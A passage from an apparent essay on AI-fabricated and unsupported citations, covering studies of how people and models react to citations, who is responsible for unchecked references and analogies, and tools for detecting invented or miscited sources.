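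The figures for wrong advice are rough because they rest on only 48 decisions. They also don't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the passages supported it. Some questions may also have produced both a plausible wrong answer and plausible passages. Testing the effect of the citations would require an experiment that varies them while keeping the answers the same, and that includes a group shown no citations.

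Even authors can miss errors in answers about their own work. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to judge a system's answers about papers they had written. The scientists noticed wrong and incomplete answers without help. A list of error types seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and citation errors. The study is too small to prove that such lists work, but it gives a reason to test them.

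There is less evidence about experts who lose trust in sound advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that some clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use AI at all. In some studies, clinicians sharply lost trust after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. A clinician who reacts this way to one invented reference may later ignore sound references.

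### Language models as readers

Language models also read citations, for example when they summarize search results. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested how citations affect models' judgment. They gave seven models 110,282 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Each citation included an author, a journal or other venue, and a year. Another model judged whether each response was a hallucination, such as a denial of a true claim.

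Fabricated citations made all seven models less accurate on true claims. The error rate rose by about 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT-5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's own figures contradict its claim that this was the worst condition for every model. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24 percent of true claims with fabricated citations, but on 42 percent of false claims with no citation.

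Fabricated citations for false claims made Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini less likely to accept the claim or otherwise get it wrong, as if the citation had prompted more scrutiny. They made the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini somewhat more likely to make these errors, and had almost no effect on DeepSeek.

The models may have made errors on true claims because they identified the citations as fake and rejected the claims along with them. That would be the second harm, because a bad citation doesn't make a claim false. But real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points. "Real" meant only that the publication existed, and half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. A medical paper cited for a point of law doesn't support it, so there is some reason for a model to discount the citation. The benchmark therefore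 can't measure how models respond to citations that support a claim.

The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 venues into four tiers, and each model's error rates differed by less than 4 points between tiers, in no regular order. An invented article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in a leading journal. Most of the seven models tested are small or inexpensive, and the strongest current models may behave differently. The result also doesn't show that human readers ignore prestige.

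### When errors become rare

As models improve, readers may check them less. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking facts altogether if AI is accurate often enough. There are good reasons to expect some decline. Checking a reference is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the reference is bad, L is the loss if nobody notices, and c is the cost of checking. This assumes that a check always finds the problem. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and a missed error takes an hour to put right. If 10 percent of references are bad, a check saves 6 minutes on average and is worth doing. If 2 percent are bad, it saves little more than a minute, and the reader does better to skip it.

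Readers can therefore reasonably check less as models improve. This becomes a problem when they underestimate p or L, or when someone else bears the loss. For example, a doctor who skips a check may harm a patient.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive for employers to motivate people to oversee it, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so even people who keep checking may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

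A better model lets more errors through in the same number of references only if the share of errors that readers miss grows faster than the error rate falls. If 10 percent of references are bad and readers miss 40 percent of those, 4 bad references in every 100 get through. If the error rate halves and readers now miss 90 percent, the number rises to 4.5. If they miss 60 percent, it falls to 3. Increased use can also cancel out better accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review system whose error rate halves while the number of applications triples, which results in 50 percent more errors.

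Some of the evidence that people check less after a run of good results comes from interviews with 12 regular AI users in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". The interviews don't show how long such caution lasts.

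An experiment with radiologists is relevant to this argument but doesn't test it directly. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Every reader started with the same ten correct suggestions, so the experiment didn't measure how much that start contributed to these large effects. Errors were also common in the remaining 40 suggestions, not rare.

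Ding and colleagues found no decline in checking across their ten questions, although they had expected one. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the session was short and nobody told participants which answers were right. People may also have other reasons for not checking. Axios mentions a study of service workers in which the main reason for not validating AI content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. None of these studies directly tested the argument by varying how often a model's references are bad and recording how often people look them up.

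The type of error a model still makes may matter as much as how rare it is. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one user reported checking answers only when they "seem wrong or unclear". A reader who does this has no reason to check a citation that looks real. A quarter of the study's participants said they checked more when an error would have worse consequences.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar weakness in a second study, in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. Participants readily caught code that visibly failed, but they often missed defects that the tests didn't reveal, even when they were highly confident. An invented reference is like a visible failure, at least for someone who looks it up, while an unsupported citation is more like a hidden defect. If search tools continue to eliminate invented papers faster than unsupported citations,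 readers will see fewer of the obvious failures that prompt them to check.

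## Epistemic responsibility for unchecked references and analogies

If readers check less as models improve, more depends on the people who pass on a model's output. Suppose the editor of a union newsletter pastes the hoist answer into an advice column without checking it. Members will assume that somebody at the newsletter knows that *Pellow* exists and that the ginger beer case fits, but nobody does. The editor didn't lie and may have believed every word, yet she still seems to have done something wrong.

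To *vouch* for something is to give other people your word for it, so that they can rely on it and complain if you had no basis. With that term, the case against the editor has five premises:

1. Someone who cites a work in support of a claim vouches that the work exists and supports the claim. Someone who supports a claim with an analogy vouches that the two cases match in the respects on which the conclusion depends.
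2. Readers, including experts, rely on this vouching because they can't check everything themselves.
3. A language model can't vouch for anything, because nobody can hold it to its output.
4. A person who passes the output on as support for a claim is therefore the only one vouching for it.
5. Responsible vouching requires adequate grounds, and the mere fact that a model produced something is not adequate grounds.

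A person who passes on unchecked references and analogies therefore vouches for them without grounds. This is a breach of epistemic responsibility even if the output is correct and no one is harmed.

### What a writer vouches for

Han, Manoharan and colleagues write in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* that "every reference in a research paper is a promise" that readers who want to check a claim will find the evidence there. Fortune (2026) describes a more demanding norm, under which references also show that authors have read and engaged with the works they cite.

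The copied mistake in references to AugMix suggests that scholars often break the more demanding norm. If they commonly cite work they haven't read, and everyone knows it, perhaps a reference gives readers little assurance.

But a norm can survive frequent breaches, as speed limits do. The dental journal that miscited Cabanac corrected the reference, which would have been pointless if authors promised nothing by citing a work. The premise also doesn't require the author to have read the work. A biologist can responsibly cite a statistics paper on the word of a coauthor who has read it.

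Writers can also choose to vouch for less. An author who cites a paper to reject it vouches only that the paper makes the rejected claim. Carnot compared heat engines to waterfalls but left open whether one of the waterfall's properties carried over. The hoist answer includes no such qualification with its statement to the worker that "You are in the same position".

### Why readers take someone's word

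In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig explains why this reliance is reasonable. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburetor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig argues that person B can have good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe something, even if B can't do A's research or follow it. Hardwig had struggled with freshman calculus and expected never to understand the evidence for relativity, but he thought it was rational to believe the physicists. If people followed Kant's advice to think for themselves on every question, they would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

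People can pass a belief along a chain in this way, with B trusting C's judgment of A. Hardwig adds that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a fact by finding out what others believe about it. The union members rely on the editor, who relied on the chatbot. No court decided *Pellow*, so the chain for that case ends with the chatbot. The chain for *Haseldine* leads to a real court that ruled on a different question.

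Hardwig also held that A's good reasons do not themselves give B evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that this creates a problem for the rest of Hardwig's view. Scientists also depend on one another's work, so if another person's word is never evidence, few experts have the evidence that the chain is supposed to reach. Counting testimony as evidence avoids this problem. The argument against the editor holds whether or not testimony counts as evidence, because she has no evidence for what she says.

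A more practical objection is that looking up a case is much easier than learning physics, so members who trust *Pellow* have themselves to blame. That is fair for any single reference, and Hardwig himself says he can choose where to be independent. But the biomedical papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 39 checkable references each. If reading enough of each source took 20 minutes, checking one paper would take 13 hours. It is also wasteful for every reader to repeat a check that the writer could do once. If a thousand members each spent five minutes looking for *Pellow*, they would spend 83 hours in total on a check the editor could have done in five minutes.

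### Models as witnesses

People learn from chatbots much as they learn from witnesses and experts, so perhaps a model's output counts as testimony. The premise that a model can't vouch for what it writes might therefore seem to need more support.

Bell's (2026) master's thesis in philosophy at Virginia Tech, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, examines this possibility. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and Bell presumes that current models have no intentions, but acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. One response is to change the concepts, as Rico Hauswald does when he proposes counting anything that indicates the truth strongly enough as an epistemic authority. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age.

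Bell prefers to keep the ordinary concepts and reason about a model *as if* it were a human testifier, wherever the comparison holds. He adapts Hesse's conditions for a good analogy to decide where it holds, and counts a difference against the comparison only if it affects the property in question. He illustrates the method with Amber Ross's argument that patients reasonably defer to doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, so the fact that nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning doesn't by itself rule out deferring to it.

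This works well for questions about reliability. Someone choosing between two experts can consider their track records, whether others agree with them and whether they are biased, and someone choosing between two AI systems can do much the same.

By Bell's own test, however, the comparison doesn't show that a model can vouch. He lists several human properties that AI systems lack, including sincerity, vulnerability to the consequences of a mistake, and being a proper target of resentment or disappointment. These matter little to whether a source is accurate, but vouching depends on them. If a colleague gives you a reference she made up, you can resent it, and she loses some of her standing. Treating the model as a witness is therefore a sound analogy for deciding whether to rely on it, but it is misaligned when the question is whether anyone has vouched for the source.

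A developer that advertises "hallucination-free legal citations", as LexisNexis did, has vouched for its product in general, but only the editor has vouched for these particular cases. Radu and Rocher similarly argue that, in research, language models can't bear accountability for the choices of developers and users, and researchers remain responsible for every claim they publish.

### Bullshit and thermometers

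In a 2024 paper and again in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. On their account, a chatbot's output is bullshit even when it is true, because nothing in the process of writing it aims at the truth.

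"ChatGPT is bullshit" objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a system which normally perceives the world has made a mistake, as when Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there. It also raises the worry that treating chatbots as agents shifts blame away from programmers and users. Replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" may not be the best remedy for that, since a bullshitter is an agent too.

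DeVilling defines bullshit in a way that needs no agent. An assertion is bullshit when its force depends on the impression it makes on an audience instead of on evidence. DeVilling argues that training on human ratings produces such assertions, and that we can judge a model's output for epistemic responsibility without supposing that the model has beliefs. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell describe a similar problem they call "careless speech". According to the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet*, they mean output that is subtly wrong, oversimplified or biased but has a confident tone.

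These accounts support the premise that models don't vouch for what they write, but they are weaker reasons to distrust the output, because how often a model is right matters more than whether it is indifferent to the truth. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, yet people rightly rely on it because its readings change with the temperature. Language models' output also depends on the facts to some extent, because training rewards correct answers and searches find real documents. In the Thai law test, for example, the newest models almost never invented a section.

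Frankfurt's description of bullshit seems to fit the editor better than the chatbot, because she could have cared whether *Pellow* existed but printed it without checking.

### Relying on a good tool

The most serious objection to the argument is that people use thermometers, calculators and library catalogues without checking every result, and nobody calls this irresponsible. If a model were reliable enough, the fact that it produced a reference would be adequate grounds for believing the reference was good.

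Some tools may already be reliable enough to trust that the works they cite exist. Tay mentions a 2023 thesis in which three early academic search tools, Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace, did not fabricate references. Shin and colleagues also found that wholly invented references were very rare in the cardiology reviews they checked. A writer who uses such a tool and knows its record has decent grounds for believing that a cited paper exists.

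The writer does need to know whether the model searched, because the same model may invent far more references when it answers from memory.

Small error rates also add up. If two references in a thousand are invented, independently of one another, a list of 50 has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one. If one in a hundred is invented, the chance is about 40 percent. Writers can't be expected to guarantee a perfect list, since at the 8 percent rate of major errors in medical citations, a human author's list of 50 would almost certainly contain one. Responsible writers need adequate grounds for each reference and must be willing to correct mistakes. What counts as adequate depends on the harm an error could do, so a reading list needs less care than advice on whether to sue.

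A tool's good record of citing papers that exist is little evidence that those papers support the claims they are cited for, and nobody has shown that current tools cite the right documents reliably enough for a writer to skip reading them. Writers can't defend unchecked analogies by pointing to a model's track record, because models have no comparable record with analogies in expert writing.

The last premise therefore needs a qualification. The fact that a model produced something is not adequate grounds *unless the writer has good reason to think this tool does this particular job reliably*. This excuses some writers who don't look up every title, but not the editor, who knew nothing about the chatbot's record on case law.

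### Right by luck

Three imaginary cases help to separate what a writer does from how things turn out.

In one example, an editor asks a chatbot for a court case about hoists. Without looking anything up, the chatbot generates a plausible name, *Marsh v. Oakden Cranes*, that appeared nowhere in its training text. By coincidence, a real case has that name, and its ruling matches the chatbot's answer. The reference isn't fabricated as defined here, since its title matches a real work. It isn't unsupported either, since readers who look it up will find the ruling the chatbot described.

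The editor's grounds are nevertheless the same as they were for *Pellow*, and she would have printed either name. She is like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. If no reader was misled, that is a good reason to blame her less, or not to punish her, but it doesn't show that she had grounds. Such luck is very unlikely with a paper's title but much more likely with a statute section number. An audit of published references would count every lucky guess as a good citation.

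Now suppose a more careful editor looks up every case in a catalogue, finds them all and reads none. She has good grounds for saying that the cases exist, but her grounds for saying that they support the column are much weaker and vary from case to case. A title sometimes states a paper's main finding, and an abstract usually does, but no one can tell from the name *Haseldine v. CA Daw & Son Ltd.* what the court decided. She would have let the unsupported citation through along with any sound ones.

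This editor did more than many people do, and she can fix the remaining problem without reading everything. She could ask a lawyer who knows the case, so that Hardwig's chain ends with someone who has read it. She could also write that *Haseldine* "may be worth looking at", so that she vouches for no more than she knows.

Suppose, as a last case, that the manufacturer had promised in writing to pay anyone hurt by one of its cables. The hoist answer's conclusion, "You have a strong claim", would then be true, but its analogy with the ginger beer would be as bad as before. The analogy would still do damage, because the worker might argue negligence and never look for the promise. A friend hurt by another company's hoist might also read the column and conclude that he has a strong claim too.

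Carnot also reached a true conclusion through a misaligned analogy, but unlike the editor, he had good grounds for it at the time. The editor lacked such grounds regardless of the manufacturer's promise.

### Fluency in place of judgment

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) takes the more radical view that the main harm from language models would remain even if their output were always correct. It uses the name *Epistemia* for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. A search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas a chatbot returns a finished answer, which gives the user the feeling of knowing something without having judged it.

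They trace this to seven differences between people and models. People start from perception and social experience, interpret whole situations, remember events, have goals, reason about causes, monitor their own uncertainty and care about the consequences of a judgment. They argue that models do none of these things and only continue text. They distinguish Epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, because automation bias applies only to sources that could in principle deserve trust.

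Quattrociocchi and his coauthors write that models lack any ability to monitor uncertainty and must always produce an answer. This part of their account already looks too strong, because Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to supply a reference and Gemini 4 Argon seldom guesses. The researchers would probably say that a refusal is only more text, but the difference hardly matters to someone who would otherwise receive an invented title.

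Their central claim also conflicts with Hardwig's. A patient who accepts a cardiologist's conclusion bypasses evaluation too, and Hardwig thinks this is often rational. So accepting a finished answer can't be harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when nobody along the chain has evaluated it.

The idea is more convincing about writers than about readers. A writer who looked for a source in a library had to see its title, and probably some of its text, before citing it, so searching involved some checking. A chatbot supplies the sentence and its reference together, so checking becomes a separate decision. This plausibly explains how honest people come to vouch without grounds, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues support it with argument and earlier research rather than by measuring how often writers stop checking.

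They also propose that disclosures state what the system did not do, such as checking its sources, instead of giving a general label saying that someone used AI. This fits the argument about vouching. If the editor had printed "We have not checked these cases", she would have vouched for much less, but her column would also have been of little use to anyone deciding whether to sue.

### Fabrication or negligence

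Rettberg, who studies digital culture, argues that publishing unchecked references from a chatbot amounts to research fabrication. "Fabrication" is ambiguous here because it can describe a made-up reference or, in the rules on research misconduct, something a person does. An article can therefore contain a fabricated reference without its author being guilty of fabrication under those rules.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Scientific misconduct*, the US Office of Research Integrity defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The federal rule defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. It covers people who act intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, but excludes honest error. Since a 2024 revision, it has defined recklessness as indifference to a known risk. A Danish definition from the 1990s covers intention and gross negligence,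 while a Swedish one from the same period mentions only intention.

The table applies these standards to four authors whose papers contain an invented reference. It considers only their state of mind.

| Author | US rule | Danish definition | Older Swedish definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up the reference on purpose | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Knows that the chatbot invents references and doesn't look | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
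| Doesn't know about the risk and doesn't look | Not covered | Depends on how careless this was | Not covered |
| Checks the references and misses one | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Most researchers who paste in references without checking them probably belong in one of the middle rows. As more of them learn that chatbots invent references, fewer can claim they didn't know. But an author who uses a search tool that very rarely fabricates references, and knows this, is hardly indifferent to the risk.

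Topaz is an example of the author in the last row. He told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had checked all his citations because he knew about hallucination, but had still missed the source that his AI tool invented. That is honest error under any of these definitions, unless the checks were careless.

Even a reckless author may fall outside the US rule, because the rule concerns "data or results" and the reference list of a laboratory study is normally neither. In a systematic review, however, the studies are the data, so a reviewer who includes the findings of an invented trial is reporting made-up data.

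Rettberg's view can be read as an analogy between invented references and invented measurements. Both offer readers support that doesn't exist. But someone who invents a measurement knows it is invented, while someone who pastes in an invented reference without checking it usually doesn't. This difference matters because misconduct rules base the verdict on what the person knew or ignored. "Negligence" is the better word for most such authors, and "recklessness" for those who knew the risk and did nothing. "Fabrication" fits when an author invents a reference on purpose or recklessly presents an invented study as data.

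Researchers disagree about how serious an offense hallucinated references are. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, the biologist David Sanders says that they might be misconduct in themselves if an author repeats them, and he treats signs of intent as relevant. A scholar who once edited the *Stanford Law Review* considers them too obviously wrong to damage the literature and thinks it is much worse to cite a real source for something it doesn't say.

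He is too optimistic about how obvious fabricated references are, given how many have got past reviewers and editors. But he is right that misrepresenting a real source can be worse, because it is harder to catch. Under the argument about vouching, both are the same breach, and so is a careless analogy. But the misconduct rules might cover a deliberate misrepresentation of a source as falsification, while they are unlikely to cover an author who prints a chatbot's bad comparison without thinking about it.

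## Checking references and analogies

The newsletter editor could have learned within five minutes that *Pellow* doesn't exist. A journal that receives thousands of manuscripts needs software to check whether references are real. Software can now do much of this checking, but it is less reliable at judging whether a real source supports a claim. Checking an analogy still requires someone who knows both of the cases being compared.

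### A reference checker, step by step

Suppose a manuscript cites an article called "Fatigue of Wire Ropes in Warehouse Hoists" (the title is made up for this example). A thorough checker handles the entry in six steps:

1. *Parse the entry.* The software splits it into authors, title, journal, year and identifier.
2. *Query several indexes.* No index is complete. The checker that Xu and colleagues built searches its own stored results, then DBLP (an index of computer science papers) and Google Scholar, and finally the open web. If nothing matches, a language model parses the entry again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the search starts over.
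3. *Score the title.* The software counts the single-character changes that would turn the cited title into the closest one it found. Dropping the "s" from "Ropes" changes one character in 41, which gives a similarity of 0.98. Replacing "Hoists" with "Cranes" changes five and gives 0.88, just below the cutoff of 0.9 that Xu and colleagues use.
4. *Resolve the identifier.* The software follows the DOI or PubMed number to see whether it leads to the same paper.
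5. *Compare the authors.* A title search alone would pass a real paper with invented coauthors.
6. *Send doubtful cases to a person.* These include titles that only some indexes contain and entries whose details conflict.

The cutoff in the third step works fairly well. Only 0.4 percent of the references in real papers scored 0.9 or below, compared with 50.3 percent of those that language models generated.

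Skipping steps when checking a reference is risky. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared checkers on a set of real and faulty computer science references. A program that only followed DOIs caught 21.8 percent of the faulty references, and more than half of the valid ones had no DOI. A match in an index can also mislead, since some indexes list works merely because other papers cite them. The checker in *CiteAudit* (2026) therefore rejects a match if the only evidence for the work is another paper's bibliography. The checker in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) can query eight indexes at once, but heavy use triggers their limits on requests, and the checker may then miss evidence that a paper exists.

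### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose that 0.27 percent of references are fabricated, the estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025, and that a checker catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of real references. Among 100,000 references, 270 are fabricated, and the checker flags about 257 of them. It also flags about 997 of the 99,730 real ones, so only about one in five of its 1,254 flags is correct.

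In general, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of references that are fabricated, d is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of real references that it flags. In this example, catching every fabrication would raise the result only from 20 to 21 percent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 34 percent.

The checkers that Kim and colleagues tested raised far more false alarms than this imaginary one. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

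| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are faulty | Flags that are right if 0.27% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with index lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Two-stage checker | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 7% |

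The first three models judged references from memory. Giving GPT-5.1 access to indexes helped it catch more errors but also increased its false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference if even one index lacked it. The two-stage checker uses a conventional program for the clear cases and passes the rest to Claude. The checker's results are probably inflated, since the researchers developed the program alongside the test.

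Software seems to work much better if it flags only the references it can't find in any index. When Xu and colleagues checked conference papers this way, their software wrongly flagged fewer than one reference in a thousand, but only 29 percent of its flags were right.

A second check can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. In the example with 1,254 flags, such a checker with the same error rates would also flag about 244 of the fabrications but only 10 of the real references. But a book missing from one index is often missing from others. New papers cause a similar problem, because they aren't in the models' training data and indexes add them late. GPT-5.1 flagged 76 percent of real papers from 2024 and 2025, although two newer Claude models did almost as well on these as on older papers.

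The choice of checker also depends on whether a real paper with wrong details counts as a hallucination, since this changed which checker came first in the comparison. Almost every model had most trouble with swapped authors and with titles that were a word or two off. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, use a middle category, "partially valid", but report only preliminary results. A flag can damage a named author's reputation, so both Kim and colleagues and *Source or It Didn't Happen* call for a person to review it before anyone acts on it.

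### Agreement and repetition

Another way to check references is to compare the output of several models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) collected 69,557 references from ten mostly small or mid-sized models in four fields. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5 percent matched a real work, compared with 87.4 percent of titles from two models and 95.6 percent of titles from three or more. Comparing repeated answers from one model also helped. When a model received the same prompt three times, 28.6 percent of the titles it gave once were real, compared with 88.9 percent of those it gave at least twice.

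This makes sense, because models tend to repeat titles they have memorized and usually vary the ones they invent. But the figures may be too high. Some prompts supplied a list of papers to choose from, and if the comparison includes those answers, the models agreed partly because they were given the same titles. The filters also discard real works that only one model has memorized. And some invented titles recur, such as "Education Governance and Datafication", the nonexistent work credited to Williamson and Piattoeva.

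The audit's hallucination rates, from 11.4 percent for GPT-5 mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, should also be read with care. Naser gave each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year gets 60 points, so the count includes altered references. Of the references counted as hallucinated, 58.3 percent scored between 65 and 79. When another model searched the web for 75 references in this range, it found 71. Counting the whole range as real would lower the overall rate from 41.7 to 17.4 percent.

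Naser also reports that no model gave a formal citation unasked in 3,030 responses, and concludes that requests for citations cause the hallucinations. But the prompts in this part of the study told the models not to cite papers, authors or references, so the result shows only that they followed the instruction. It doesn't show what they do when nobody mentions citations, as when the injured worker asks whether he can sue.

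### Semantic entropy

Repetition is easy to measure with titles, but two ordinary answers can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure of uncertainty that allows for this. They put the same question to a model ten times and use another model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

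H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose the question is whether a manufacturer must pay for a defect that the user had noticed. If all ten answers mean "no", the entropy is 0. If seven mean "no", two mean "yes" and one means "only if the user had no choice", the entropy is 0.80. Ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.35 for the seven-two-one split.

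In tests on 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for entropy based on wording alone. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on any particular model.

The method can group answers incorrectly. In one example, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", and the method treated these as conflicting answers. A larger limitation is that the measure reflects a model's uncertainty rather than its error. If a model misreads *Haseldine* the same way every time, the entropy is 0 even though the answer is wrong. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that the measure also misses some of the model's uncertainty, and propose using the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

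Sampling several answers takes more compute than generating one, though *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers an estimate that needs less. Sampling also requires access to the model and the prompt, which an editor with a finished manuscript rarely has. The editor could use another model to measure how predictable the text is, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the second model's uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the text.

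### Checking whether a source supports a claim

To check whether a source supports a claim, software has to find the sentence that makes the claim, obtain the source, locate the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that does this for whole manuscripts. The tool found the full text of 57.6 percent of 992 references, ranging from 86 percent in computer science and physics to 35 percent in biomedicine. Many of the others were behind paywalls. It located the right passage in 98 percent of abstracts but only 68 percent of full papers.

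In a test on eight manuscripts, the tool's verdicts matched a human reader's 71 percent of the time. In most of the disagreements, the tool chose "partially supported" where the reader chose "supported", which wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't let a bad citation through. If the 57.6 and 71 percent figures both held for the same manuscript, the tool would give the right verdict on only about four references in ten, so Mocan and colleagues leave the decision to the reviewer.

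In *BibAgent*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to handle paywalled sources as well. When BibAgent has the full text, it selects the most relevant paragraphs and uses a small model to judge whether they imply or contradict the claim. If the small model's confidence is low, a larger one judges the citation several times. BibAgent then returns the majority verdict, or no verdict if the majority is too narrow.

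When a cited source is behind a paywall, BibAgent checks the claim against what open-access papers say about the source. It groups their statements and weights each group based on its papers' citation counts and journals. A group counts +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. If groups with 60 percent of the weight support the claim and groups with 10 percent contradict it, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Scores above 0.3 count as support and scores below −0.3 as a miscitation. BibAgent abstains if it has fewer than six papers.

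With GPT-5 as the underlying model, BibAgent scored 98.8 percent when it had the full text, compared with 92.1 percent for GPT-5 reading the whole paper. Without the source, BibAgent scored 80.3 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for GPT-5 with web search. The task is harder than these scores suggest. All 6,350 test items were miscitations, so the test didn't measure how often BibAgent wrongly flags good citations. A system also passed an item if at least one of three attempts had the right verdict and explanation, so a system that succeeded on 60 percent of single attempts would score 94 percent if the attempts were independent.

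A more serious weakness of the method for paywalled sources is that many papers can misreport the same source. Mocan and colleagues mention a study in which Greenberg traced an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage through a network of 242 papers. A vote among those papers could well have supported the claim. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce shared misconceptions and favor prestigious work.

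### Signals inside the model

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model, as it writes, for signs that a citation is unsupported. They had two small Llama models write reports from up to 15 retrieved documents. Still, 93 of the smaller model's 301 citations were unsupported, as were 107 of the larger model's 572.

FACTUM takes four measurements when the model writes a citation number. The first is how closely the model's internal state matches the passages it is drawing on. The second is how much attention goes to the first token of the input, which seems to help the model combine information. The third is how strongly the layers that store knowledge from training affect the result, and the fourth is whether that effect points in the same direction as the information from the documents. A simple classifier then combines the four.

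Dassen and colleagues found that what a model learned in training had a stronger effect when its citation was correct. They suggest that this knowledge helps confirm what the documents say. The finding runs against a common explanation for unsupported citations, that models rely too much on what they learned in training.

FACTUM is still a weak detector. On the larger model, its best version caught 69 percent of the unsupported citations, but only a third of its flags were right, compared with 19 percent for flagging citations at random. FACTUM also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't check pasted text or the output of a model whose weights are secret.

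### When a model is the judge

Most of these methods rely on a language model's judgment at some point. In the FACTUM study, a larger Llama model labeled which of the smaller Llama models' citations were unsupported. In the BibAgent test, one model wrote the miscitations, a second model and human experts checked them, and another model graded the explanations.

Suppose a model misreads 10 percent of its sources and a second model checks its citations. If the second model misses a random 10 percent of the errors, 1 percent of the citations are wrong and undetected. If it misreads the same sources in the same way, all 10 percent go undetected. Models trained on similar text are likely to share some mistakes. For example, a model that wrongly applies the ordinary 30-day appeal deadline to a case against a federal agency might well approve another model's answer that makes the same mistake. Li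 and colleagues also warn that a model may echo a claim's wording instead of checking the claim against the source.

Model judges can still be useful. When people checked 100 of the Llama judge's decisions in the FACTUM study, the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.68 and 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But agreement on a sample of citations doesn't show that the judge would catch the hardest errors, which people may miss too.

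### Questions to ask about an analogy

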